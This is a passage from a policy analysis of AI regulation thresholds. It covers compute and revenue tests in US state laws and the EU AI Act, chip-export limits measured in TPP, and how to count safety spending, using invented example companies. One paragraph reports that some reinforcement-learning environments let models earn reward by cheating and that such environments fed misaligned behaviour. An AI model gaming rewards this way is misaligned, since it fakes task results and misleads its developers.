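All three laws have two tiers. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or started training, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a short report with each new frontier model, giving basic facts such as its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. A "large frontier developer" also passes the revenue test. It must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, summarise its risk assessments and regularly report on risks from its internal use of its models. In New York and Illinois, it also pays a share of the regulator's costs.

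The fines also depend on the revenue test. In California and New York, the main civil-penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. The same was true of Illinois's engrossed bill, a version that preceded the final act. Larkfield, with $90 million in revenue, would have to report incidents in all three states but would not be fined under these clauses for failing to do so.

The revenue test counts a company's earnings from all its businesses. A supermarket chain that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer even if it never sold access to the model. A private university with a teaching hospital can also take in more than $500 million a year. New York exempts its universities' academic research, but the other two states do not. Government bodies fall outside the New York and Illinois laws because both define a "person" as an individual, a company or another nongovernmental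 group.

The same definition matters when organisations train a model together. It includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so four companies that each contributed 0.3 × 10²⁶ operations to one model would have used 1.2 × 10²⁶ as a group. California's act has no such wording, so the result there is less certain.

Whether a company that modifies another developer's model is covered depends on a small difference in wording. Suppose Corvane adds 5 × 10²⁵ operations to Larkfield's model. The modified model has taken 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations in total, so it appears to be a frontier model in all three states. But California and New York define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computation to pass the 10²⁶ threshold. Corvane itself has used only half that much, so on the natural reading it is not a frontier developer. Illinois applies its definition to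 anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications". A regulator could argue that this includes the computation behind the original model, and Corvane could reply that it used only its own 5 × 10²⁵ operations. None of the three laws has a rule like the EU's one-third rule to settle the question, and none mentions distillation.

Larkfield may also worry about being blamed for Corvane's changes. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that Hochul's agreement with legislators would have let a developer explain in an incident report what it did not know about a model that an unaffiliated company had modified. The amended act's reporting section does not include this, but the act does let a large developer argue that someone else was responsible for the harm.

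### Lists of signatories and classified tests

A commitment can name the companies it applies to, so that nobody has to count or estimate anything to know which ones are covered. The White House Accord of September 2026 works this way. It is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026). But a company that does not sign has made no commitment under it, however large its models are.

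The other method is to test what a model can do. In June 2026 President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directs federal agencies to create a classified benchmark of models' "advanced cyber capabilities" within 60 days. The agencies also set the score above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify after consulting officials from the White House and the federal cybersecurity agency.

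The designation leads to early government access to the model. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico, reports that a draft called for access up to 90 days before release and that the signed order significantly shortened that period. According to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*, participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using this section of it to create a mandatory licensing system.

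A test of this kind can catch a dangerous model whatever it cost to train, including a distilled one. Compared with a count of operations, it also more directly measures the ability that worries the government. But it covers only one kind of danger. A model that could help someone design a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

Because the threshold is classified, developers will find it hard to train a model to score just below it, but they also cannot work out their own status. They can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies, according to eWeek's *Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking to Vet Powerful AI Models*, and the order has the agencies share their assessments with developers. Competitors and the public cannot check the result. California's legislature, by contrast, wanted definitions that a developer can apply before training begins and that outsiders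 can verify.

### Four developers under each rule

The rules give different results for these four invented companies:

- **Northgate** is a large American laboratory with revenue of $12 billion. It trained its main model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations and signed the Accord.
- **Larkfield** has a model at 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and revenue of $90 million. Suppose it has also raised $2 billion from investors.
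- **Tamarind** has released its distilled model, at 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, for anyone to download under a free and open-source licence. It earns $700 million a year, all from video games.
- **Corvane** has added 5 × 10²⁵ operations to Larkfield's model and sells the result in the EU and the United States. Its revenue is $900 million.

Suppose also that Northgate's and Tamarind's models score above the NSA's threshold and the other two do not.

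| Developer | EU AI Act | California and New York | Illinois | Executive order | Accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northgate | Systemic-risk provider | Heavier duties | Heavier duties and audit | Covered, voluntary | Signed |
| Larkfield | Systemic-risk provider | Lighter duties | Lighter duties | Not covered | Not signed |
| Tamarind | Provider with reduced duties | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, voluntary | Not signed |
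| Corvane | Systemic-risk provider | Probably not covered | Unclear | Not covered | Not signed |

Northgate is the only company that every rule covers. Larkfield's revenue alone exempts it from the heavier duties in all three states. The EU has no revenue test for systemic risk, so it treats Larkfield like Northgate.

The state laws do not cover Tamarind because its model used too little computation, so its $700 million in revenue is irrelevant. In the EU it is a provider because its model can be downloaded there. The Act exempts open-source providers from some paperwork if their models do not carry systemic risk, so Tamarind only needs a copyright policy and a public summary of its training data. To keep the exemption, it cannot charge for commercial use, restrict the model to research or require services with many users to get a separate licence. If the computation used to make the parent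 model counted, Tamarind would lose the exemption and have the same EU duties as Northgate.

In this hypothetical, Tamarind's model also has hacking abilities that worry the NSA. The model would get little attention under a rule based on training compute, and the test that does identify it imposes no duty. The American government could ask for early access to Tamarind's next model, but Tamarind, as a company in Singapore, would have little reason to agree.

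The uncertainty is greatest for Corvane. If Illinois counts the computation behind the original model, Corvane's revenue puts it in the heavier tier and it needs a yearly audit, but if the state counts only Corvane's own computation, Corvane has no duties under the act. If Corvane instead bought control of Larkfield, the affiliate rule would move Larkfield into the heavier tier in all three states. A minority stake without control would leave Larkfield in the lighter tier, however much Corvane invested.

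### Arguments for and against revenue tests

California's legislature wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and much of the cost of compliance does not depend on a company's size. If the heavier duties cost $5 million a year (an invented figure), they would take about 0.04 per cent of Northgate's revenue but almost 6 per cent of Larkfield's. A revenue test is also predictable, because a company can tell from last year's accounts whether it is covered, whereas estimates of computation can differ by a third or more. Revenue also gives some indication of how many people use a company's products, though only a rough one when the revenue comes from other businesses.

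The compute test already excludes almost all small companies, which weakens the argument about them. At Larkfield's prices, training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $112 million. A company that can pay for this is not small in the usual sense, although the price will fall. A company just over the threshold is also not clearly "behind the frontier".

The revenue test also fits poorly with California's instruction to the Department of Technology to keep the definition of a large frontier developer aimed at "well-resourced" companies. Larkfield, with $2 billion from investors, is well resourced by ordinary standards. AI start-ups often spend heavily on training before they have many customers, so a revenue test tends to miss them while they are building their most advanced models.

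The delay makes this worse. If Larkfield's revenue rose from $90 million in 2027 to $900 million in 2028, it would stay in the lighter tier until January 2029. By then its model might have been in wide use for a year.

Revenue can also be unclear, because none of the three laws defines "gross revenues". Suppose a cloud company sells access to Larkfield's model for $600 million and passes on $400 million to Larkfield. Larkfield might report either figure as revenue, depending on the accounting treatment, and only $600 million would put it over the threshold. Audited accounts would show which treatment Larkfield chose, but the legislature may have intended the other one.

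The obvious replacements also have drawbacks. New York's abandoned cost test would miss companies with access to cheap chips, and the number of developers it covered would rise and fall with prices. A test based on money raised from investors would cover start-ups but miss a laboratory funded internally by a rich parent company, unless it were combined with a revenue test.

Using revenue for fewer purposes may be better. It is a reasonable basis for deciding who should pay the regulator's costs or hire an outside auditor, but not for deciding who must assess catastrophic risks or face a fine for hiding a serious incident, because a model's danger does not depend on its developer's sales. The three state laws use the same $500 million threshold for nearly all of these duties, so a company just below it is exempt from inexpensive duties as well as expensive ones.

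## Counting chips and data-centre capacity

A training-compute threshold applies only once a developer has at least planned a training run. The chips for that run leave the factory months before it starts, pass through customs and are installed in a building that uses a lot of electricity. Some rules therefore limit the hardware, regardless of its intended use. A regulator can count hardware from a list of chips and their makers' specifications, without estimating utilisation or the amount of training data.

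Counting chips is easier because few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need, and the Dutch company ASML is the sole maker of one essential type of machine. They think an authority could track every new chip from the factory onward, and most draft AI treaties would depend on such tracking. Chips already sold are harder to find. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located the buildings for only 15 per cent. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, which is enough power for roughly 10,000 H100s. The 758 or so H100s at the American limit on remote access would use less than a tenth of that.

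### Total Processing Performance

The American limit is in TPP, the measure of speed weighted by bit length. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the exact formula in words, which in symbols is:

TPP = 2 × M × b

Here M is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps, in trillions per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers. A multiply-accumulate step multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, so it counts as two operations. An H100 can perform 494.75 trillion of these steps per second on 16-bit numbers. Its TPP is therefore 2 × 494.75 × 16, or 15,832, slightly more than the 15,824 that the European Commission's rounder speed gives. The difference matters only for totals close to the limit of 12,000,000 TPP. For example, 758 H100s exceed the limit with the higher figure (12,000,656 TPP) but not with the lower one (11,994,592 TPP).

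Two other conventions have larger effects. First, TPP uses the lower of two speeds that Nvidia advertises. The higher speed is twice as high and applies to calculations in which the chip can skip zeros. With that speed, 379 H100s would pass the limit. Second, if a chip's TPP differs between bit lengths, the highest value counts. The table compares several chips, using the National Law Review's approximate TPP values.

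| Chip | TPP | H100-equivalents by TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1.00 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 1.32 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 2.27 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 3.41 | 223 |

Operators often buy the newest chips in racks of 72. Three racks of B300s come to 11.7 million TPP, just under the limit, and a fourth brings the total to 15.6 million.

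### What counts toward the 12 million

The November 2026 rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre gives, or will give, certain companies access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP. These are companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The Bureau of Industry and Security will review applications case by case and may approve deals above the threshold.

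Only the capacity available to those companies counts. A data centre with 10,000 H100s that rents 700 of them to a Chinese company counts as 11.1 million TPP and needs no licence under this test. Renting out 800 would raise the count to 12.7 million.

Data centres count together if they are "linked", meaning that they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a single system. A digital link is enough, according to Morrison Foerster. Otherwise an operator could stay under the limit by serving one Chinese customer from three sites with 300 H100s each, or 4.7 million TPP per site. The three sites total 14.2 million TPP when counted together. But because the rule adds up only linked data centres, the same customer could rent 300 H100s from each of three unrelated operators whose sites shared no work, and none of the three would exceed the limit.

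The rule is less clear about how to treat several customers of one data centre. Suppose five unrelated Chinese start-ups each rent 200 H100s. Each has access to 3.2 million TPP, and together they have 15.8 million. The rule's preamble refers in one place to computing power for "companies" and in another to "an entity", and law firms' summaries vary in the same way. If the limit applies to each customer separately, a data centre could serve any number of small customers without a licence.

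The limit also does not depend on how long the chips are rented. A Chinese company that rents 1,500 H100s for a week exceeds it, but one that rents 700 for three years does not. At half their peak speed, the 700 chips would perform about 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations in that time, which is 73 times as many as the 1,500 would in a week and over three times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Counting chip-hours would reflect the difference, but a supplier would have to know how long each rental will last.

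A second test applies to small data centres. Since November 2023, American rules have required a licence to export advanced chips "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in a restricted country. The agency now interprets this to include a data centre where such a company remotely uses more than half of the computing capacity, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). A centre that has 400 H100s and rents 250 of them to a Chinese company is at a third of the 12-million limit, but the supplier of the chips would have needed a licence because the customer has 62.5 per cent of the capacity.

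The agency maintains that the older rule has always meant this, and it advises companies that broke it to report themselves. Many companies had reason to think otherwise. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency had previously advised that providing computing capacity as a service was not subject to its rules. It had also supported a bill to expand its authority over remote access, which suggests it doubted that it already had that authority. Morrison Foerster calls the agency's claims about past deals "contestable".

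The new rule's text does not cover data centres in the United States, because chips installed there have not left the country. A Chinese company could rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without triggering the rule, but renting 800 in Portugal would require a licence.

### Whose capacity it is

The headquarters test covers a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, even if all the subsidiary's staff and customers are there. As worded, the test also covers an American company's subsidiary headquartered in Shanghai. It does not cover a company run from London merely because a Chinese citizen founded and runs it.

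Because ownership can be hard to trace, a chip seller must obtain information about how the data centre checks its customers, including whether anyone from a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls them. This is meant to stop companies from avoiding the limit through restructurings or spin-offs. If the data centre will not or cannot provide enough information, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use unless the seller can resolve the doubt. This gives the seller a strong reason to ask, but the seller still relies on a count that the data centre supplies.

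The rule can also reach a customer with no Chinese owner. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that it covers customers that train models for restricted companies or provide models to them. If Larkfield rented its 31,200 H100s abroad and supplied its model to a company in Beijing, its data centre might need a licence even though Larkfield has no Chinese parent. Read broadly, the rule would cover many AI companies with Chinese clients. How much of Larkfield's capacity would count is uncertain. It could be all 31,200 chips or only the few that serve the Beijing client.

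The count can change after the chips arrive. If a data centre in Portugal buys 2,000 H100s for local customers and later rents 800 of them to a Chinese company, it needs a licence for the new use, as the National Law Review explains. Centres that were already above the limit when the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence.

### Recommender systems and the five extra countries

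The exclusion for commercial recommender systems applies to tools "exclusively designed and exclusively used" to suggest products, services or content to users. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) describes the qualifying systems as non-generative, which rules out chatbots and image generators. The exclusion also requires that the data centre's computing power serve only such systems and that a report be filed with the agency. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) predicts that some social media and e-commerce companies will benefit.

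A Chinese online retailer could therefore use 2,000 H100s abroad to rank products, but it would be well over the limit if it used them to train a language model. If it also trained a language model on 500 of them at night, the agency might count only those 500, at 7.9 million TPP, or all 2,000, at 31.7 million. Legal 500 lists the details of the exclusion among the rule's open questions. An exclusion that depends on use also loses much of the advantage of counting hardware, because a list of chips does not show what they are used for.

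Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customer is and regardless of the 12-million limit, because the agency considers the risk that chips will be diverted from these countries higher than normal. Requirements of this kind now apply to about 45 countries, up from about 40. In the five new countries, recipients with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports.

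The result depends heavily on nationality. Tamarind, the invented Singapore developer, would need a licence to receive eight H100s for its own office, even if it had no Chinese customers. An American-owned competitor in the same building would not need one under this requirement. A Malaysian data centre that served only local hospitals would also need a licence, but a Portuguese centre could rent 700 H100s to a Chinese company without one, as long as that was less than half its capacity. The requirement makes some sense if the worry is smuggling after delivery, since a smuggler can resell even a small shipment, but it does not measure how much computing power a Chinese company can use.

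### The AI Diffusion Rule

The November rule also ended an earlier attempt to limit chip exports by country. The Biden administration's Bureau of Industry and Security published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, dividing the world into three tiers. According to Mondaq's *Trump Administration Charts New Path On AI Export Controls* (2025), the rule allowed exports to 19 low-risk places with few restrictions, effectively prohibited them to 25 embargoed places, and capped them for every other country.

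Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* describes a limit for each middle-tier country of 790 million TPP (total processing performance) over a set period, or about 50,000 H100s. A country could double this limit by making certain commitments to the US government. The basic limit would have allowed about 14,600 B300s. Because the limit was set in TPP, it would have allowed fewer chips as each chip became faster.

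Every middle-tier country received the same basic allocation, so India, with 1.4 billion people, had the same limit as Iceland, with about 400,000. The tiers also split the EU. Ten of its 27 members, including Germany and Spain, were in the top tier and had no limit, but others, including Poland and Portugal, had one.

A licence exception covered small orders, up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. The Bureau of Industry and Security counted shipments from all exporters to the same final recipient, so nobody could avoid the limit by buying from several suppliers. The November 2026 limit is less than half as large, but the two are hard to compare because the older one limited what a recipient could receive in a year, while the new one limits how much capacity a data centre can make available at any time.

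Large companies with a special authorisation to build data centres abroad also faced limits. A company from a top-tier country could place at most 25 per cent of its computing power outside that tier, and at most 7 per cent in any single country there. An American company also had to keep at least half at home. The Bureau of Industry and Security measured these shares in aggregate TPP and included chips owned by parents and subsidiaries. An American cloud company that owned the equivalent of one million H100s could place 70,000 in Brazil. If it added 100,000 at home, its limit for Brazil would rise to 77,000. A company could therefore raise its limits abroad by building more in the United States, which may have been part of the purpose.

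Chipmakers and many governments objected to the rule. ABC News' *Trump administration rescinds curbs on AI chip exports to foreign markets* quotes Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, who told senators that the rule had signalled to 120 nations that they might not be able to rely on American AI. A European Commission spokesperson complained that the rule would downgrade dozens of countries to "second-tier status". Some AI companies supported it. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime.

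The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. In August 2026, a copy on CustomsMobile, a site that reproduces trade regulations, still included instructions for applying for a licence to export to a country with a TPP allocation. One provision, the headquarters test, stayed in force. The Diffusion Rule had moved it to a different part of the regulations, and Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement* (2026) reports that the agency confirmed in May 2026 that companies still had to follow it.

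Officials also considered a replacement that counted chips by name. According to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, a draft would have given faster approval to shipments of up to 1,000 Nvidia GB300s and required talks between governments for clusters of 200,000 or more. If each GB300 counts as one B300, those thresholds equal about 3,400 and 682,000 H100s. Nvidia also uses the name GB300 for a unit with two B300s, and counting those units instead would double both figures. The government withdrew the draft in March 2026, and the formal rescission of the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November.

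### H100-equivalents as a common unit

Converting TPP into H100s makes these limits easier to picture, but the conversion assumes that peak speed is what matters. To see how much depends on that assumption, suppose a data centre has 400 H100s, 400 H200s, 200 B300s and 2,000 H20s. The H20 is a slower Nvidia chip with fast memory, and the Institute for Progress' *The H20 Problem* lists it among the chips that American companies sold freely to Chinese firms.

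The table converts the fleet into H100-equivalents in three ways, using Nvidia's published specifications for 16-bit speed and memory bandwidth, which is the amount of data a chip can move to and from its memory each second.

| Chips | By TPP | By 16-bit speed | By memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 H100s | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 400 H200s | 400 | 400 | 573 |
| 200 B300s | 682 | 455 | 478 |
| 2,000 H20s | 299 | 299 | 2,388 |
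| **Total** | **1,781** | **1,554** | **3,839** |

The highest total is almost two and a half times the lowest, mostly because of the H20s. Without them, the totals would range only from 1,255 to 1,482.

The B300 works six times as fast on 4-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so its TPP is higher at 4 bits, and the higher value counts. A developer that trains in 16-bit arithmetic doesn't benefit from the 4-bit speed. For that developer, a B300 is equivalent to 2.27 H100s, the same as a B200, even though its TPP is 3.41 times an H100's.

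The H20 has about 15 per cent of an H100's peak speed but 19 per cent more memory bandwidth. To write one token, a chip must read every active parameter from memory. If a model's active parameters take up 70 gigabytes, an H100 can read them at most 48 times per second and an H20 57 times, so the H20 could produce text faster for a single user. When a chip serves many users at once, it can use each read for all of them, so calculation speed matters more. Peak speed is also usually the better guide to a chip's performance in training.

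Together, 5,000 H20s have a TPP of 11.8 million, just under 12 million, but the memory bandwidth of almost 6,000 H100s. A limit based only on TPP therefore suits a rule about training better than one about running models, although the November rule aims to cover both.

Under the US Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy, a chip bound for China qualifies for easier licensing only if its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second and its TPP is below 21,000. The B200 and B300 fail both conditions, while the H200 and MI325X meet them, although the MI325X's TPP is only 81 below the limit.

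The same policy caps total shipments to China and Macau. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the aggregate TPP of a product shipped there may not exceed half the aggregate TPP of the same product shipped to American customers. Because the cap compares a product with itself, counting chips would give the same result. If Nvidia sold 100,000 H200s to American customers, it could send up to 50,000 to China and Macau, subject to licences. Those 50,000 chips would provide about as much computing power as the Diffusion Rule would have allotted to Poland.

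It would be more direct to convert between chips using measured throughput, the work a chip does on a real task. Suppose H100s reach 45 per cent of their peak speed on a 16-bit training job, while B300s reach 35 per cent because they spend more time waiting for data. Each B300 would then do the work of about 1.8 H100s. Better software could raise that figure within months, and training a different model could lower it. A regulator would have to choose a standard task and have it run on each type of chip, whereas it can look up TPP before a chip leaves the factory.

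## Counting money spent on safety

A figure for safety spending depends on how a company sorts its own accounts, whereas a regulator can look up a chip's speed in its maker's specifications. Bengio, Hinton and 23 other researchers proposed the best-known minimum for safety spending in 2023, in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal *Science* published in 2024. Their proposal, which has no legal force, is that large technology firms and government funding bodies spend "at least one-third of their AI R&D budget" on "addressing the above R&D challenges and ensuring AI safety and ethical use".

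The "above R&D challenges" are nine areas of research. Five are about making models reliable: oversight and honesty, robustness in new situations, understanding a model's inner workings, reducing bias, and preparing for failures that researchers have seen only in theory or the laboratory. The other four are testing for dangerous capabilities, testing whether a model would use them, assessing risks to society, and building defences against misuse. The closing words about "ethical use" could cover much more.

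Bengio and colleagues give no calculation for the one-third figure. They describe it as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", but if the other two-thirds all went to capabilities research, safety would get half as much as capabilities. According to the Canadian news site The Logic, Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, which would give safety half the budget.

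The wording changed as others repeated the call. A Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2023) still applied the target only to AI research and development, but The Logic wrote of a third of companies' "budgets", which would include sales and administration. Chinese and Western scientists who met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023 asked leading developers to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety, but did not mention ethical use. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) cites the proposal and OpenAI's 2023 pledge of 20 per cent of its computing as forerunners of plans to reserve computing for safety. No major AI company or government appears to have adopted the one-third target.

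### Which work counts as safety

Almost any definition of safety spending would include testing for dangerous capabilities and alignment research, which tries to make models pursue the goals their developers intend. It is less clear whether security counts. Bengio and colleagues want companies to protect their models from state-level hackers, but they list this under governance measures rather than research challenges. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists security first among its four headings, followed by safeguards against misuse, alignment and policy. The policy heading includes advocacy, so a company that counted everything under these headings could include the cost of lobbying for AI regulation.

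Content moderation prevents some of the harms that "ethical use" suggests, but much of it is daily operation, not research. Compliance spending is also hard to classify, because a company that California already requires to publish a risk framework would have to pay to write one even without a pledge. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts "societal resilience" as a way to make automated AI research safer, so work on cyber defence and biosecurity outside the model could count too.

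The largest disputes are likely to be over training that makes a model both safer and more useful. In April 2026 Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement-learning environments, the tasks on which its models practise, for about a month. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company flagged over 10 per cent of them for problems, including tasks on which a model could earn a reward by cheating. The company had found that such environments contribute disproportionately to misaligned behaviour. But fixing them also improves the product, because the model learns to finish a task instead of faking the result.

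Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues call this problem "entanglement" in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, noting that some safety work advances capabilities and some safety measures need advanced capabilities to work at all. Anthropic makes a broad version of the second claim in its prospectus for investors, contending that it must make AI more powerful to make it safer, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *Safer AI through more powerful models?* Used as an accounting rule, that argument would let a company count nearly all its research as safety spending.

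When work serves both safety and other aims, a counting rule can classify it by its main purpose, split the spending between the aims, or count only the extra cost of safety. Suppose Northgate, the large invented laboratory, spends $600 million training a model to follow instructions, which makes it more helpful and better at refusing dangerous requests. A main-purpose test counts all $600 million or none of it. An even split counts $300 million. If Northgate would have spent $450 million on a version with no safety goal, an extra-cost rule counts $150 million.

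The extra-cost method comes closest to measuring what a pledge is meant to fund, but it relies on Northgate's own estimate of what a project that never took place would have cost. An even split is arbitrary, but an auditor can check it. The main-purpose test gives the company the strongest incentive to rewrite a project description.

### One budget and three percentages

Suppose Northgate budgets $10 billion for AI research and development, with $7 billion for computing and $3 billion for staff. All figures in this table are invented.

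| Activity | Total ($ million) | Computing | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | 140 | 50 | 90 |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Security | 550 | 50 | 500 |
| Content moderation | 350 | 150 | 200 |
| Compliance | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Training that serves both safety and usefulness | 2,300 | 1,900 | 400 |
| Other research and development | 6,500 | 4,820 | 1,680 |
| **Total** | **10,000** | **7,000** | **3,000** |

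A narrow definition counts only alignment research and dangerous-capability testing. A middle definition adds security, content moderation and compliance, and a broad one also counts the mixed training.

| Definition | Safety spending | Share of whole budget | Share of staff costs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $200 million | 2% | 4% |
| Middle | $1.2 billion | 12% | 31% |
| Broad | $3.5 billion | 35% | 44% |

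Measured against the whole budget, Northgate meets the one-third target only under the broad definition. The $2.3 billion of mixed training decides the result.

Counting only staff costs raises all three shares, because most of Northgate's other research money goes on chips. The middle share rises most, from 12 to 31 per cent, because security and compliance depend mainly on people. Either denominator can be reasonable as long as the safety figure follows the same rule. If Northgate included computing in its safety spending but left it out of the total, its broad share would be an impossible 117 per cent, but its middle share would be 40 per cent, which a reader might well accept.

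Anthropic's accounts show how much it can matter whether computing is counted. Business Standard's *Anthropic's IPO filings*, another Reuters report, puts the company's 2025 operating expenses at $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for computing and infrastructure. A third of the total would be $4.2 billion, but a third of the total excluding computing and infrastructure would be $1.8 billion. Neither figure is a third of the research budget, because operating expenses also cover the rest of the business.

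Computing bills also include the cost of serving customers. Using one frontier laboratory's 2026 accounts, Gan finds that at least 73 per cent of its computing spending went to things other than serving paying customers. A research budget should exclude the rest, which could be up to 27 per cent.

### What the Frascati Manual would count

Governments have faced a similar problem in research statistics for decades. Under the Frascati Manual, which the OECD first published in 1963 and last revised in 2015, work counts as research and development only if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic, and transferable or reproducible. A software project must also depend on a scientific or technical advance, which rules out routine debugging and maintenance.

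Inventing a way to detect deception in a model would count. Running an established set of hacking tests on every new release probably would not, because that is routine testing, even if the results are alarming. Developing a new way to isolate an AI system could count, but patching servers, reviewing users' posts or filing a compliance report would not.

Suppose all of Northgate's alignment research qualifies as research, along with $20 million of its testing and $100 million of its security work. The other $940 million in the middle definition would not qualify, so it would come out of both the safety figure and the total. If the rest of the budget qualifies, the total falls to $9.06 billion. The middle share drops from 12 per cent to 2.9 per cent, and the broad share from 35 per cent to 28 per cent, which is below the target.

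This reading fits the "AI R&D budget" in the proposal by Bengio and colleagues better than a count that compares everyday operating costs with research spending. But a company would get no credit for hiring people to watch for misuse, even though that might reduce more harm than funding another research project. A pledge could avoid this by setting separate amounts for safety research and safety operations.

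The manual is less useful for deciding what research is for. Under its rules, governments classify their research budgets by main objective, such as health or defence, and AI safety has no category of its own. The $2.3 billion of mixed training would still need a separate rule.

Frascati statistics record the full price of equipment in the year of purchase, while company accounts usually spread it over the equipment's life. A company that buys $6 billion of chips to use for three years would record all $6 billion in the first year under the Frascati rules, but perhaps $2 billion a year in its own accounts. Its safety share under the Frascati rules would dip in the first year and then recover, even if its safety work didn't change.

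### What companies and governments disclose

Anthropic did not disclose in its draft prospectus how much it had spent on safety research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. It said there that returns on its safety investments were unclear and that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled staff.

The newspaper also reports figures that Anthropic published separately for a sample week in July 2026. Safety received 6 per cent of the computing that the company devoted to AI research and development, and 12 per cent of the computing for the part of that research driven by AI. The figures can both be correct because they have different denominators, but a company could look more generous by quoting the second. Neither is an annual budget in dollars. One week may not be typical, and computing shares leave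 out salaries.

Some costs of caution never appear as spending. Anthropic disclosed in the public version of its prospectus, filed in October 2026, that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. The delay may have cost Anthropic more in lost sales than a year of alignment research costs, but a spending count would include only the security work done during the delay.

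The budgets of official AI safety institutes are a poor measure of government safety research. IFP recommends that Congress give the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models, at least $84 million a year. Even if Congress approved $84 million, that would be a third of public spending on AI research only if the total were $252 million. Some of the money would also fund other work IFP proposes for the centre, such as advising senior officials.

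Outside indexes mostly measure things other than spending. The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures how much companies disclose. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the university's yearly AI Index, reports that the average company score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with major gaps in disclosure about training data, computing and the effects of models after release. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades companies in areas such as risk assessment and information sharing, but does not produce a spending total.

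Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications are about safety. This happens to match Northgate's narrow share, but it measures papers rather than spending. A company that published none of its safety research would add nothing to the count, and a university group could add several papers on a small grant.

### Anthropic's 150 engineers

Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort began in early April, and by early summer most teams had met the conditions for returning to their old work. Some researchers also moved from training models to safeguards and security, and product teams stopped developing most new features.

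*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, cites the public prospectus for a headcount of about 5,300 at the end of September 2026, so the group of 150 would be just under 3 per cent of the company. If each engineer costs $1 million a year and the move lasted three months, the work would have cost $37.5 million. If the company reported the yearly cost of 150 safety engineers, it would announce $150 million for the same three months of work.

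Not all of this is clearly safety spending. Anthropic was worried that its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers, so there is a good case for counting work to prevent its theft. Reliability work can mean preventing dangerous failures, but it can also mean keeping a paid service online. Privacy work protects customers, and many software companies with no advanced models do it. If the engineers divided their time equally among security, reliability and privacy, a count limited to security would include $12.5 million. The narrow definition in the Northgate example would include none of it.

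The move also shows why job titles are a poor guide to safety spending. A product engineer who spends three months restricting access to a model's parameters does more for security than a safety team member who spends that time preparing a product launch. Time records would help, but few outsiders could check them.

### Whether a spending target would help

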